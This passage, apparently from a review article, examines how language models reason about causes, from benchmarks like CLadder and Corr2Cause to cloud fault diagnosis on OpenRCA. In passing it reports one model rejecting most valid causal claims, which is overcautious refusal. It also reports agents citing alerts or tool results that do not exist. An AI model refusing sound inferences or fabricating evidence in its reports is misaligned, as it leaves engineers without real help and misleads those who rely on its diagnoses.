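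High scores can also come from shortcuts. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models on CLadder, another benchmark whose questions come from a public generator. When they deleted the description of the causal graph, which a formal solution needs, the models lost at most 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when numbers needed to calculate the answer were deleted. A random forest, a statistical method that does no causal reasoning, reached 87% using surface features of the text. For many questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to get the right answer.

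Clarke and colleagues suspect that the models learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. As further evidence, they report that leading models score at chance on a similar benchmark, CounterBench. That result is harder to interpret because CounterBench's questions may themselves be peculiar. The team's random forest, a simple classifier trained only on CLadder, got 79% of them right, beating every leading model by almost 30 points.

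The same worry applies to Corr2Cause, which has been public since 2023, and Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used only its original wording. But o3-mini also had to write out the correct links and arrows at each stage, which is hard to do from surface patterns in the final answers.

A model can also appear competent by refusing to infer causes. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the invalid causal claims about observational evidence but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. GPT-5.2 rejected all of the invalid claims and accepted 90% of the valid ones. An agent that rejected every causal claim would pass the invalid half of such a test but couldn't help find the cause of an outage.

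### Inferring cause from order

A different experiment tested whether models assume that an earlier event caused a later one. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) invented 100 events with names like "event12" and decided which events caused which. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models, from 2023, on thousands of statements about the order of these events. Then they measured which of three options a model rated most likely: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other.

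At first the models learned only which name tends to come first in a sentence, an even cruder cue than order in time. Joshi and colleagues call this the position heuristic. When the training text always mentioned X first ("X preceded Y"), the smallest model picked the right cause in 93% of cases if the test sentence also put X first, and in 2% if it put Y first ("Y is caused by X"). When the training text always had the form "Y followed X", which describes the same order in time, the figures were 0% and 100%. Larger models also used the heuristic, but reversing the names in even 10% of the training sentences greatly weakened it.

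When the word order was fully mixed, the models relied on the time order instead. They concluded that the earlier event caused the later one more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options. This error is called the post hoc fallacy. The largest model (70 billion parameters) made it more often than the smallest (7 billion).

The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The test had no option for "can't tell", so a careful model would use the order to rule out "Y causes X" and then have to guess between the other two options. It would pick "X causes Y" half the time, so 50% is a fairer threshold than 33.3%. Also, X really did cause Y in every pair that Joshi and colleagues tested. They counted "X causes Y" as an error because the training text didn't justify it.

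Joshi and colleagues removed the habit by further fine-tuning the model on data that included explicit statements that some events cause others and that some do not. For pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "neither causes the other" more often than "X causes Y". Order in time doesn't justify that answer either, so the model perhaps learned a new default.

No one seems to have published a repeat on recent models, and fine-tuning a model on invented events is very different from having an agent read a log. But a year later, *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) found sensitivity to word order in ordinary prompting too. It tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and some became markedly less accurate when a text mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if the causal link was only implied. Those models are also old now. Still, anyone who builds an agent can easily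 check for this sensitivity by giving it the same events in a different textual order, with the timestamps unchanged, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

### Reconstructing order from execution logs

A model has no need to guess about order in the vector-clock logs that Georgiev and colleagues generated. They simulated four processes called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. Each event carries four counters, one per process, and receiving a message brings the receiver's counters up to the sender's. One event happened before another if none of its counters is larger and at least one is smaller:

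- Alice sends a message at [2,0,0,0] and Bob receives it at [2,2,0,0]. No counter of Alice's is larger than Bob's and one is smaller, so the sending happened before the receipt.
- Dave saves a checkpoint at [0,0,0,3]. Bob's first counter is larger than Dave's, but Dave's last is larger than Bob's, so the two events are concurrent.

Besides counting concurrent pairs, the models had to find the latest recovery line. A recovery line is a set of saved checkpoints, one per process, from which the whole system can safely restart. The set is invalid if, for example, Bob's checkpoint includes a message that Alice had not yet sent at her own checkpoint.

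Unlike the three models that wrote scripts (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.7), DeepSeek couldn't run code. It got none of the 26 counts right, even for logs of 100 events, which have 4,950 pairs to compare. Gemini, which did not always write a script, counted correctly in 22 of the 26 logs but found only 12 of the recovery lines. Seven open models without tools produced no correct counts. Georgiev and colleagues tested no model both with and without code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, but because the task consists of thousands of small comparisons, code almost certainly explains the difference.

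The same models did far worse at diagnosing faults in a small simulated network. GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus 4.7 named the right type of fault in 8, 11 and 11 of the 14 faulty logs. They gave fewer complete diagnoses, mainly because they often got the time of onset wrong. No model fully diagnosed a fault in which two nodes route traffic to each other in a loop, because its main symptom is that expected messages are missing. Four of the five hosted models identified the loop and the two nodes but missed the onset by more than 15 seconds.

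An otherwise valid argument from the order of events can lead to the wrong conclusion if the onset time is wrong. An agent that dates a fault too late may blame an event that happened after the fault began, and one that dates it too early may rule out the real cause.

### From stated premises to raw logs

Corr2Cause gives the model the information that A and C are independent given B. A raw log doesn't state this, so an agent has to work it out by choosing the variables, dividing the log into periods, counting occurrences, and deciding whether a small difference is noise.

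With the amount of data in the busy shop, that last step is unreliable. Suppose that deployments did some harm after all, and raised the failure rate in busy periods from 50% to 70%. The log has 80 busy periods with a deployment and 20 without. The standard error of the difference between the two failure rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{80} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.12$$

so a real difference of 20 points is only about 1.6 standard errors. A conventional test on these busy periods would miss it roughly six times in ten. The Peter–Clark algorithm would then treat deployments and failures as independent given busyness, remove the link between them, and reason flawlessly from a false premise.

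A single outage is worse still, because it provides one sequence of events for each component and no population to test. Independence tests also can't orient a link between two variables without a third. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, propose a way round this. They replace the event names with random symbols and use a language model to measure how predictable each sequence is:

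$$S_{X \to Y} = -\log P(X) - \log P(Y \mid X)$$

Prasad and colleagues use a language model to score two sequences, X and Y, in both orders, and take the order with the lower score as the causal direction. The method did better than standard algorithms on synthetic sequences and on real monitoring data. Each score is the negative logarithm of the joint probability of X and Y, so under the ordinary rules of probability the two scores would be equal. They differ here because the language model estimates each order separately. The method therefore depends on the assumption that causes followed by effects are easier to predict than the reverse. It also assumes that one sequence directly causes the other, so if a failing disk had caused both, the method would still pick one of them as the cause.

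*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) suggests that gathering evidence is now a bigger obstacle than drawing conclusions from it. In 3,802 runs, thirteen models experimented on simulated systems with hidden causal structures. An analysis of their actions traced 94.5% of their mistakes to the choice of experiments and the rest to inference. Relaxing the resource limits did not reliably help. An agent with only a log can't run experiments, but it does choose what to search for and which periods to compare. Claude's search for a single error name was a bad choice of that kind.

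A low score on Corr2Cause is also poor evidence that an agent will be bad at diagnosis. By design, the test excludes everything engineers know about their systems. If a configuration file shows that the checkout service calls the database, an agent doesn't need to infer from correlations whether the two are connected.

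## Sixteen reasoning errors found in cloud fault diagnosis

Researchers at the University of Waterloo gave models the kind of system knowledge that Corr2Cause leaves out and examined how the models argued from it. Their study, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, is the source of two bad causal claims mentioned earlier, one about a background save that started after the anomalies and one about a machine that did not host the service it supposedly slowed down. The researchers knew the true causes because they used records of 300 faults that other groups had injected into two test systems.

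### Alerts, a graph and three hypotheses

An agent that reads raw telemetry can fail because it writes a bad query or never opens the right file. The Waterloo team wanted to test reasoning alone, so ordinary programs first reduced the telemetry to alerts:

- From the logs, a program kept error messages and rare messages. If a component repeated a message many times, the program kept only the first.
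- From the metrics, it raised an alert whenever a measurement moved more than three standard deviations from its average, and marked it "up" or "down".
- From the traces, a statistical method picked out calls between services that took unusually long or returned an error code.

The team also drew a graph of each system by hand from its documentation and configuration files. The nodes are services, the running copies of each service, databases, caches and host machines. The links show which component calls which, where data flows and what runs on what. Outside an experiment, an agent would often have to work out much of this structure itself.

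Each model had to use this material to produce three hypotheses, ranked by likelihood. Each hypothesis consisted of a component, a fault type from a fixed list, a path through the graph from that component to an alert, and a written justification.

The models used three workflows. In the first, a model received the alerts and the whole graph and answered in one pass, without tools. In the second, called ReAct, it received only the alerts and queried the graph one tool call at a time, reading each result before choosing the next call. In the third, called Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan, carried out the steps with the same tools and revised the plan as results came in. The tools could show a component's alerts, list its neighbours, or list every path between two components.

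The team tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 in two sizes (4 and 32 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Command R+ (104 billion) and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't call tools, so it ran only in one pass, which leaves 16 combinations of model and workflow. The team ran each combination on ten versions of each fault, which differed in the order of the alerts, the format of the graph and the kinds of alert included. The resulting 48,000 runs (300 × 16 × 10) cover only 300 faults.

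The easier dataset has 152 faults of 5 types in 10 possible places. The harder one, from OpenRCA, has 148 faults of 15 types in 56 possible places.

### Accuracy compared with guessing

The team scored location and type separately, and also checked whether a single hypothesis had both right. The larger Qwen model did best on this combined score. One of its three hypotheses had both right in 36% of cases on the easier dataset and about 9% on the harder one. Its first hypothesis had both right in 31% and 3.5% of cases, respectively.

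The model did far better than three random guesses, which would be right in 6% and 0.4% of cases. But random guessing treats every combination of place and type as equally likely, and some were much more common. In the easier dataset, 40 of the 152 faults were session timeouts and 36 were missing files, and each type occurred in only two places. The study's published fault counts can be used to calculate how well a program would do if it ignored the alerts and always gave the same three well-chosen answers.

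| Dataset | What the top three had to contain | Random guessing | Same three answers every time | Qwen 3 (32B), best workflow for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Right type | 60% | 76% | 51% |
| Easier | Right location and type together | 6% | at least 38% | 36% |
| Harder | Right type | 20% | 29% | 25% |
| Harder | Right location and type together | 0.4% | at least 6.7% | 8.8% |

The models did not have these frequencies, so their scores must come at least partly from the alerts. But with so few distinct faults, a model could reach 36% on the easier dataset by recognizing only session timeouts and missing files.

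On the harder dataset, models often gave the right location in one hypothesis and the right fault type in another. Qwen's top three hypotheses included the right location in 24% of cases and the right fault type in 25%, but only 9% of cases had both in the same hypothesis.

Letting a model investigate, either step by step or by planning first, did not reliably make it more accurate, and it made the smallest models less accurate. On the easier dataset, Llama 3.2 had the right location among its three hypotheses in 31% of cases in one pass, 23% step by step and 5% with a plan. Much of the drop to 5% came from runs that broke down, for instance by exceeding the step limit. Such errors occurred in 77% of Llama 3.2's plan-first runs and 87% of the smaller Qwen's. On average, step-by-step runs took 40% longer than one pass, and plan-first runs took 354% longer.

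### Valid paths and wrong causes

Investigation did improve the paths of some capable models. On the easier dataset, at least one of Llama 3.3's three paths was valid in 61% of cases in one pass, 73% step by step and 78% with a plan. Command R+'s rate fell from 44% in one pass to 23% step by step.

A path counts as valid if every step in it is a link in the graph, whether or not the fault travelled along it. In the shop, a path from the database through the checkout service to the web server is valid even when the database is working perfectly. One of the tools also listed every path between two components, so a model could get a valid path by copying one. On the harder dataset, Llama 3.3 working step by step gave a valid path in 73% of cases but the fault's correct location and type in under 2%.

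The smaller Qwen model shows the opposite mismatch. Working step by step on the easier dataset, it found the fault's location and type in 29% of cases but gave at least one valid path in only 2%, so more than nine in ten of its correct diagnoses lacked one. It queried the graph in only 23% of its step-by-step runs, so it usually had to guess how the components were connected.

### Removing one kind of alert

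The team also reran the same models on the same faults, withholding the logs, metrics or traces. Because this is an intervention, it supports a causal claim about which inputs the models used. Without metrics, accuracy in locating faults typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, accuracy in identifying fault types fell by up to 13 points, probably because the wording of a log message often suggests the type of fault.

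Removing traces often helped, raising path validity by up to 28 points and the combined score by up to 6 or 7. The researchers read the runs and found that models given traces focused on which service called which and neglected other connections, such as two services sharing a host. The many noisy trace alerts also obscured rarer signals.

The result applies only to these models and to this way of turning traces into alerts, so traces may still contain useful information about causes. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, the master's thesis behind the study, Riddell (2026) suggests giving a model a short summary of what is abnormal in the traces, such as a bottleneck in one named service, instead of a long list of slow calls.

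### The sixteen errors

The researchers built their list of errors by reading 30 outputs and writing down recurring problems, then refined it over seven rounds with 20 new outputs each. They used GPT-5 to label 3,073 runs with the final list, about 100 for each combination of dataset, model and workflow. The thesis reports the share of runs with each error and divides the errors into general reasoning faults, faults specific to diagnosis, and faults in carrying out an investigation.

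| Error | Group | One pass | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | General | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Causal link without support | General | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Fabricated evidence | General | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Reversed time order | General | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Anchoring on one hypothesis | General | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Logical fallacy | General | 11.6% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
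| Self-contradiction | General | 14.6% | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out | Diagnosis | 37.7% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | Diagnosis | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Misread metric | Diagnosis | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Blaming the component that reports a symptom | Diagnosis | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Repetition without progress | Investigation | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
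| Excessive speculation | Investigation | 0.3% | 22.2% | 20.9% |
| Failure to update | Investigation | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Treating an imagined tool result as real | Investigation | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Arithmetic mistake | Investigation | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

Fabricated evidence means citing an alert that does not exist. In the example given to the judge, a model's output cites a rise in disk activity on a database service at 12:05, but no such alert exists. This is the easiest error to catch because a program can check whether the alert exists.

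Sometimes a model blames the component that reports a symptom. For example, a web service logs an error in a service it depends on, and the model names the web service as the root cause. Newer models can avoid this mistake. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a shopping cart service logged 609 refused connections to an inventory service during the failure, up from 43 before it, and its successful stock look-ups dropped from 3,205 to none. GPT-6 Luna correctly blamed the inventory service rather than the cart service.

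An unsupported causal link is one that neither the alerts nor the graph can justify, such as a claim that the machine affected a service it does not host. The judge's instructions allow plausible speculation that fits both the alerts and the graph, so the high rates of this error do not just reflect a penalty for proposing ideas.

Under "too little evidence", the alerts are real but do not justify the claim. The judge uses a checklist that asks whether the suspected cause came first, whether there are enough alerts, whether there is a mechanism, whether the evidence separates this cause from its rivals, whether it is clear where the alert came from, and whether the evidence is as specific as the claim. For instance, a rise in memory use across all copies of a login service can't show that the second copy is at fault. The checklist does not require evidence of what would have happened without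 the suspected cause, which alerts from a single failure could hardly provide.

Anchoring and failure to update are easy to confuse. A model that anchors settles on one hypothesis early and doesn't explore others. In one example, the model plans to check which machines host three services but checks only the first. A model that fails to update keeps a claim after new evidence contradicts it. In another example, the model guesses that a web service runs on host 4, a tool reports that it runs on host 2, and the final answer still relies on host 4.

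In the Waterloo study, the judge found failure to update in 5% of step-by-step runs and 13% of plan-first runs. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for heavy vehicles, cites the study as showing that agents rarely change course once they have a theory, even when tools contradict it. The rates don't support that claim or show that agents usually do change course, because the study doesn't report how many runs contained a contradiction.

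Other studies have also found early commitment but haven't measured how common it is. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested 11 models and reports that some agents settled on a plausible hypothesis after inspecting one abnormal component, then stopped without checking alternatives. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) classified 100 failed diagnoses made by a simple step-by-step agent. In 57, the agent stopped before it reached the true cause. In the other 43, it had seen signs of the true cause but ranked it too low or left it out. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show whether successful runs stop early just as often.

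### What the rates leave out

The request for three hypotheses probably raised several of these rates. A model confident in one cause still had to supply two more, and the researchers noticed that models often strained to come up with the second and third. The judge flags a run if any of the three is poorly supported. If each hypothesis independently had a 47% chance of resting on too little evidence, about 85% of runs (1 − 0.53³) would have at least one such hypothesis. An 85% rate per run can therefore mean that about half of the hypotheses had adequate evidence.

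Under another rule, the judge skips the remaining checks on a hypothesis once it finds fabricated evidence in it. Reversed time order and unsupported links are therefore probably more common than the table shows.

The columns are also hard to compare. A model working in one pass gets no new evidence, so it has almost no chance to make the error of failing to update. The judge could mark anchoring only if the model had a chance to explore. Plan-first runs may show lower rates of weak evidence partly because some broke down before producing any hypotheses.

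### Errors that went with wrong answers

Anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update were the four errors most clearly associated with wrong answers. Runs with any one of these errors were at least 15 percentage points less likely to contain a correct answer than runs without it, and at least 45% less likely in relative terms. This held whether answers were judged on the fault's location, its type or both together.

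Two of the errors that matter most for causal justification are blaming the component that reported the problem and relying on too little evidence. Runs with either error, however, were somewhat more likely to contain the right answer. This is probably an artefact of the scoring. A run counts as correct if any of its three hypotheses is right and as flawed if any of them is flawed, so a run with a correct first hypothesis and a flawed third one counts as both.

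Does anchoring cause wrong answers? The comparison is observational, and it has an obvious possible confounder. The study breaks these figures down by workflow but not by model or dataset, so a hard dataset could produce both more errors and more wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error is completely harmless, but occurs in 10% of runs on the easier dataset and 30% on the harder one. Suppose also that accuracy is 30% on the easier dataset and 4% on the harder one, with or without the error. With equal numbers of runs from each:

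$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.04}{0.1 + 0.3} \approx 10.5\%$$

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no error}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.7 \times 0.04}{0.9 + 0.7} \approx 18.6\%$$

A harmless error would then appear to make a correct answer 44% less likely, a gap of 8 percentage points. That is about half the smallest gap in the study, so this much confounding would not explain the whole result. Differences between models could add to the confounding.

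The study's data contain a probable case of confounding. In step-by-step runs, correct answers were about one and a half times as likely when excessive speculation was present. In plan-first runs, excessive speculation was strongly associated with wrong answers. The researchers cite execution errors as the likely reason, since 81% of the plan-first runs with excessive speculation also had an execution error, compared with 0.5% of the step-by-step runs.

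The judge's instructions may have strengthened the link between errors and wrong answers because they include the true root cause. They also include a warning not to mark an error merely because the model got the answer wrong, but seeing the true cause may still make the judge more likely to mark errors in those runs. Labelling the same runs again without the true cause would be an easy way to check.

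Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 diagnostic runs on another benchmark and traced wrong diagnoses to overlooked evidence, misread evidence and unsupported reasoning. To prevent these errors, they added two safeguards, one to keep claims tied to the evidence and one to verify the diagnosis. The errors became less common, and accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 points in every set-up tested. This is much better evidence than observation alone that such errors reduce accuracy. It isn't conclusive about any particular error, because the safeguards also make the agent do extra work, which could itself improve accuracy.

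### How reliable the labels are

Two of the study's authors reviewed 30 of the 3,073 labelled runs. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study doesn't make clear whether this measures the two authors' agreement with each other or with the judge. The sample is also too small to assess agreement on rarer errors such as failure to update, which would appear in only about two of 30 typical runs.

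Agreement that high is unusual for labels of this kind. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, two people separately labelled 60 runs using 17 categories of error, with a kappa of 0.47. A model judge's agreement with them was slightly higher, at 0.54. The tasks and categories were different, and the Waterloo team had spent seven rounds refining its definitions, which should have improved agreement. The broad pattern of common and rare errors is probably sound, but small differences between columns could easily be noise.

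### Newer models

All six models were small or old by late 2026, and newer ones are much better at finding the faulty component. Bi and colleagues tested three mid-priced models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) on 90 faults from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA. With simple set-ups that left the investigation to the model, the first answer was correct in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 5.5% for random guessing. In the Waterloo study, the highest first-answer accuracy on location was 36% on the easier dataset and 11% on the harder one.

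Newer models do not account for all of that gap. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 194, often because the records already showed trouble before the fault or the telemetry contained no sign of it. The Waterloo team removed overlapping faults and data gaps from its easier dataset but did no comparable check that the telemetry contained evidence of each fault, so some of its faults may have been impossible to diagnose.

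The thesis concludes that a single prompt is often enough for diagnosis with the open models then available. But in the newer tests, a single call was the weakest of the three simple set-ups, and a general coding agent that wrote its own analysis programs was the strongest. Published diagnostic agents that fixed part of the investigation in advance did worse than all three, at 16% to 53%. Extra steps seem to help when the model is capable and can choose them itself.

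Bi and colleagues scored only the component names, so their results can't show whether the sixteen errors have become rarer. Lu and colleagues analysed runs of Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were available in early 2026, and those models still made errors of the same kind. In one run, the agent reached the service that had caused the failure but never looked at its metrics, then went back and blamed the service that showed the symptom.

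## OpenRCA: naming the cause and tracing how the fault spread

OpenRCA, the benchmark that supplied the Waterloo study's harder dataset, normally gives an agent raw telemetry files and requires it to find the anomalies itself, whereas the models in the Waterloo study received short lists of alerts. Xu and colleagues collected 335 failures from three systems: a telecom database, a bank and an online market. The dataset contains over 68 GB of telemetry, or 523 million lines.

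Each question gives a half-hour window and asks for the faulty component, the time the fault began, the reason for it, or a combination of these. The prompt lists every allowed component and reason. An answer counts as correct only if every requested part is right, though the time can be off by up to a minute. A random guess at both component and reason has a 1 in 840 chance of being right for the market and a 1 in 112 chance for the bank.

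### Scores since 2025

The first scores were very low. When Xu and colleagues put a sample of the telemetry into one long prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 3.9% of cases. It solved 5.4% when the sample contained only the 53 of 1,263 measurements that engineers had marked as useful. Its best score was 11.3%, inside an agent where a controller decides what to examine and an executor writes and runs the Python code to examine it.

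Other researchers have since run the same agent with newer models. Kim, Park and colleagues tested five in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* They also cite the strongest results published before their own, which came from RCAFlow, an agent that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows.

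| Agent | Model | Telecom | Bank | Market | All 335 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | – | 11.3% |
| Original | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8% | 19.9% | 6.1% | 12.5% |
| Original | GPT-5.2 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 14.2% | 22.1% |
| RCAFlow | DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 40.4% | 34.5% | 38.8% |

The totals in the last two rows are derived from the three systems' scores. LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9% on the benchmark by Xu and colleagues.

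*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Its first answer was right in 55% of telecom cases, 57% of bank cases and 23% of market cases. The original agent with the same model got 36%, 36% and 23%. The telecom and bank percentages are consistent with test sets of only 11 and 28 cases, so they are rough. The results are also not directly comparable with the table because these agents could give several ranked answers. Still, they agree with Bi and colleagues' finding that a plain coding agent beats agents that investigate in a fixed way.

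### Why the original agent failed

Kim and colleagues wanted to know what went wrong in their 1,675 runs (335 cases with each of five models). Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the runs by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had mistaken a symptom for the cause, and the researchers reviewed the labels. These were the most common errors within a run:

| Error | Share of runs | Lowest and highest model |
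|---|---|---|
| Misreading what the data mean | 71% | 67%, 80% |
| Skipping a relevant component or measurement | 64% | 54%, 74% |
| Taking a symptom for the cause | 40% | 34%, 45% |
| Writing faulty code | 27% | 2%, 66% |
| Relying on one kind of telemetry | 27% | 12%, 39% |
| Looking at the wrong time | 23% | 14%, 34% |
| Not checking a finding against another source | 19% | 12%, 35% |

Some agents examined only processor load, although the prompt also listed network measurements. Many of the timing errors came from mismatched time zones in the dataset.

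The top two errors were common in all five models, but this doesn't establish Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the shared agent design is the main cause. The models also shared the same telemetry, labels and judge, and they may share a weakness that language models have in general. To isolate the design's effect, somebody would have to change the design and keep everything else the same.

Kim and colleagues tested two new prompts on 70 bank tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. One required a hypothesis for each kind of measurement, and the other described the common errors. The first made the agent look at more data, but neither made it much better at finding causes, because it kept misreading what it found.

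They also changed how the two parts of the agent communicate. The executor normally sends back only a summary, so the controller can't check whether the code followed its instructions. When the executor also returned its code and full output, communication errors fell by up to 15 percentage points. Correct diagnoses rose from 0 to 2 out of 41 for GPT-5 mini, from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2 to 3 for Solar Pro 2. The fall in communication errors is convincing, but the counts of correct diagnoses are too small to show much.

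### Causal discovery on thirty data points

An alternative is to use algorithms that statisticians designed for finding causes. Gopal and Krishnan tried four of them, including the Peter–Clark algorithm, on 70 faults from one of the market's two deployments. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that uses no causal graph and ranks components by how far their measurements stray from normal.

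Every method was given a hint about which type of metric file to search, and giving that hint requires knowing the answer. With it, the simple program ranked the right component in its top three in 64% of cases, compared with 40% to 53% for the four algorithms and about 35% for chance. Without the hint, the simple program fell to 14%, which is close to chance under that condition.

The algorithms had only about 30 readings per measurement, one for each minute of a half-hour window, and the containers alone had 640 usable measurements. So few readings make tests of independence even less reliable than in the busy shop. Granger causality, one of the four methods, tests whether changes in one series help to predict later changes in another, but if a fault spreads within seconds, readings taken once a minute show all the changes at the same time. Gopal and Krishnan point out that these are limits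 of the set-up they tested, and longer records might give the algorithms a fairer test.

Two other published agents also did badly on this deployment, partly because they can't give some of the required answers. RCLAgent, which follows traces, named the right component in 8 of the 70 cases and never gave a complete answer. It doesn't report a start time, and traces show calls between services but not the machines they run on. The first stage of an agent called GALA put the true component on its shortlist in 14 cases, all of them faults in a single copy of a service. The shortlist contains only such copies, so it couldn't include the true component in the 51 cases with a different kind of label.

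### The cost of preferring the earliest anomaly

In Gopal and Krishnan's own pipeline, ordinary programs first pick out the unusual readings, and GPT-5.2 then reasons about them. The prompt sets out five steps: list the anomalies, group them by component and time, analyse each group, select the cause and reflect on the choice. The selection step favours whatever went wrong first.

On the market's second deployment, the agent solved 11 of 78 cases with all five steps. It solved 19 with only the preference for the earliest anomaly removed, and 22 with none of the five steps.

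Choosing the earliest anomaly in the window can lead to the wrong cause. A root cause does come before its effects, but the first anomaly may belong to another failure. Xu and colleagues call OpenRCA's failures real. The systems were real, but Gopal and Krishnan describe the faults as injected. In the deployment whose timing Gopal and Krishnan checked, the median gap between injections was under 27 minutes, so the half-hour window often overlaps with the previous fault.

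With the preference in the prompt, 53% of the start times the model gave fell on the edge of the window, where no fault began. Without it, 15% did, and the median error dropped from 700 seconds to 34. In one case from the first deployment, the model detected that the shipping service was reading gigabytes from disk, which was the true fault. It classified the reads as a knock-on effect because they had started later, and named the checkout service as the cause, though that service's disk reads were about 155 times smaller.

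Gopal and Krishnan intervened by deleting the preference, but they ran this test only once, on one deployment. The gain from deleting all five steps was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They also haven't tested whether leftovers from earlier faults misled the model.

Knowledge of the faults helped more. Gopal and Krishnan had GPT-5.2 compare its reasoning on the first deployment with the correct answers and write rules from the comparison. Under one rule, the model diagnoses a disk-reading overload when disk reads jump suddenly, even if processor load is also abnormal. On the second deployment, these rules raised the score from 11 cases to 28, and the gain remained significant after correction. Rules the model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements raised it to just 15. The learned rules without the five steps gave the best result,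 33 of 78.

RCAFlow's scores are consistent with this, because it solves only about 12% of the cases without its knowledge base. The failure of Kim and colleagues' prompts is too, because they contained general advice about investigating but no facts about what a particular fault looks like. However, about a quarter of the learned rules concern how to choose between candidates or where to place the start time, rather than facts about faults, and seven are explicit warnings against choosing the earliest.

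### Incidents that the telemetry may not settle

Low scores might also be the benchmark's fault. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that no investigator could reliably recover some of the labelled causes from the data supplied. Traversal sells diagnosis software, and the article goes on to recommend the company's approach without reporting any test of it. But its examples are specific enough to check. All three come from the bank:

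- Case 0 has the label "high memory usage" for a database server. Traversal reports that memory use was about 98% before, during and after the injection, so nothing marks the start of a fault.
- Case 60 has the label "high disk space usage" for a web server. Traversal found anomalies in 13 components, many of them with more anomalies than the labelled one. The bank's answer list has only 14 components.
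- Case 47 has the label "high JVM CPU load", meaning heavy processor use by Java programs, on one of two similar servers. The two behaved almost identically, and the labelled one got faster during the incident.

Xu and colleagues' description of their data suggests that the three bank cases should be solvable. Three experienced engineers checked whether the telemetry pointed to each labelled cause. The team removed cases where it didn't, where it pointed to a different cause or where data were missing, which cut 412 records to 335. However, this check came before Traversal's objection and does not answer it. If the engineers knew the labels when they looked, they could have found evidence for a cause they would not have identified on their own. The benchmark's data are public, so anyone can settle the first case by plotting one server's memory use.

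Evidence from other cases suggests that the problem exists but is far from universal. Bi and colleagues found no evidence of the fault in 56 of the 542 cases they screened. Gopal and Krishnan didn't audit the bank cases, but they gave GPT-5.2 the correct answers for the 70 market cases and asked it to trace the evidence for each part. It found no evidence for the reason in 8 cases, for the component in 1 case, and for the start time in 1 case. They point out that these are minimum figures, because a model that knows the answer can support it with evidence that fits several answers equally well.

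If the data fit several causes equally well, a better model won't help. Suppose one case in ten fits four causes equally and the rest are clear. The best possible agent would score 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 92.5%, on average by guessing among the four. An agent that reported the tie instead would score 90%, because OpenRCA gives no credit for it.

The label records what somebody did to the system, which may differ from what the telemetry supports. An agent can therefore match the label by luck, or miss it while giving the answer that best fits the evidence. In case 0, the injected fault may have made no difference if memory was already full. Many injections have no effect that users would notice. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) describes a dataset that required each injection to have a visible effect on users and kept 1,430 of 9,152.

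Traversal also objects that OpenRCA leaves out deployments, configuration changes and feature flags, and includes little information about how components depend on one another. Leaving out changes is a serious gap because engineers often look for recent changes first, and in the shop example the deployment was the suspect. The lack of dependency information leads to a limitation of the labels, which identify only where the trouble started. An agent can match a label without knowing how the fault reached the users.

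### Following a known fault forward

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Xu, added the missing propagation path, the chain of components through which a fault spread. The new benchmark has 500 cases labelled with both this path and the root cause. Their labelling protocol, PAVE, starts from a fault that an experimenter injected and checks each step from cause to effect, a method they call forward verification.

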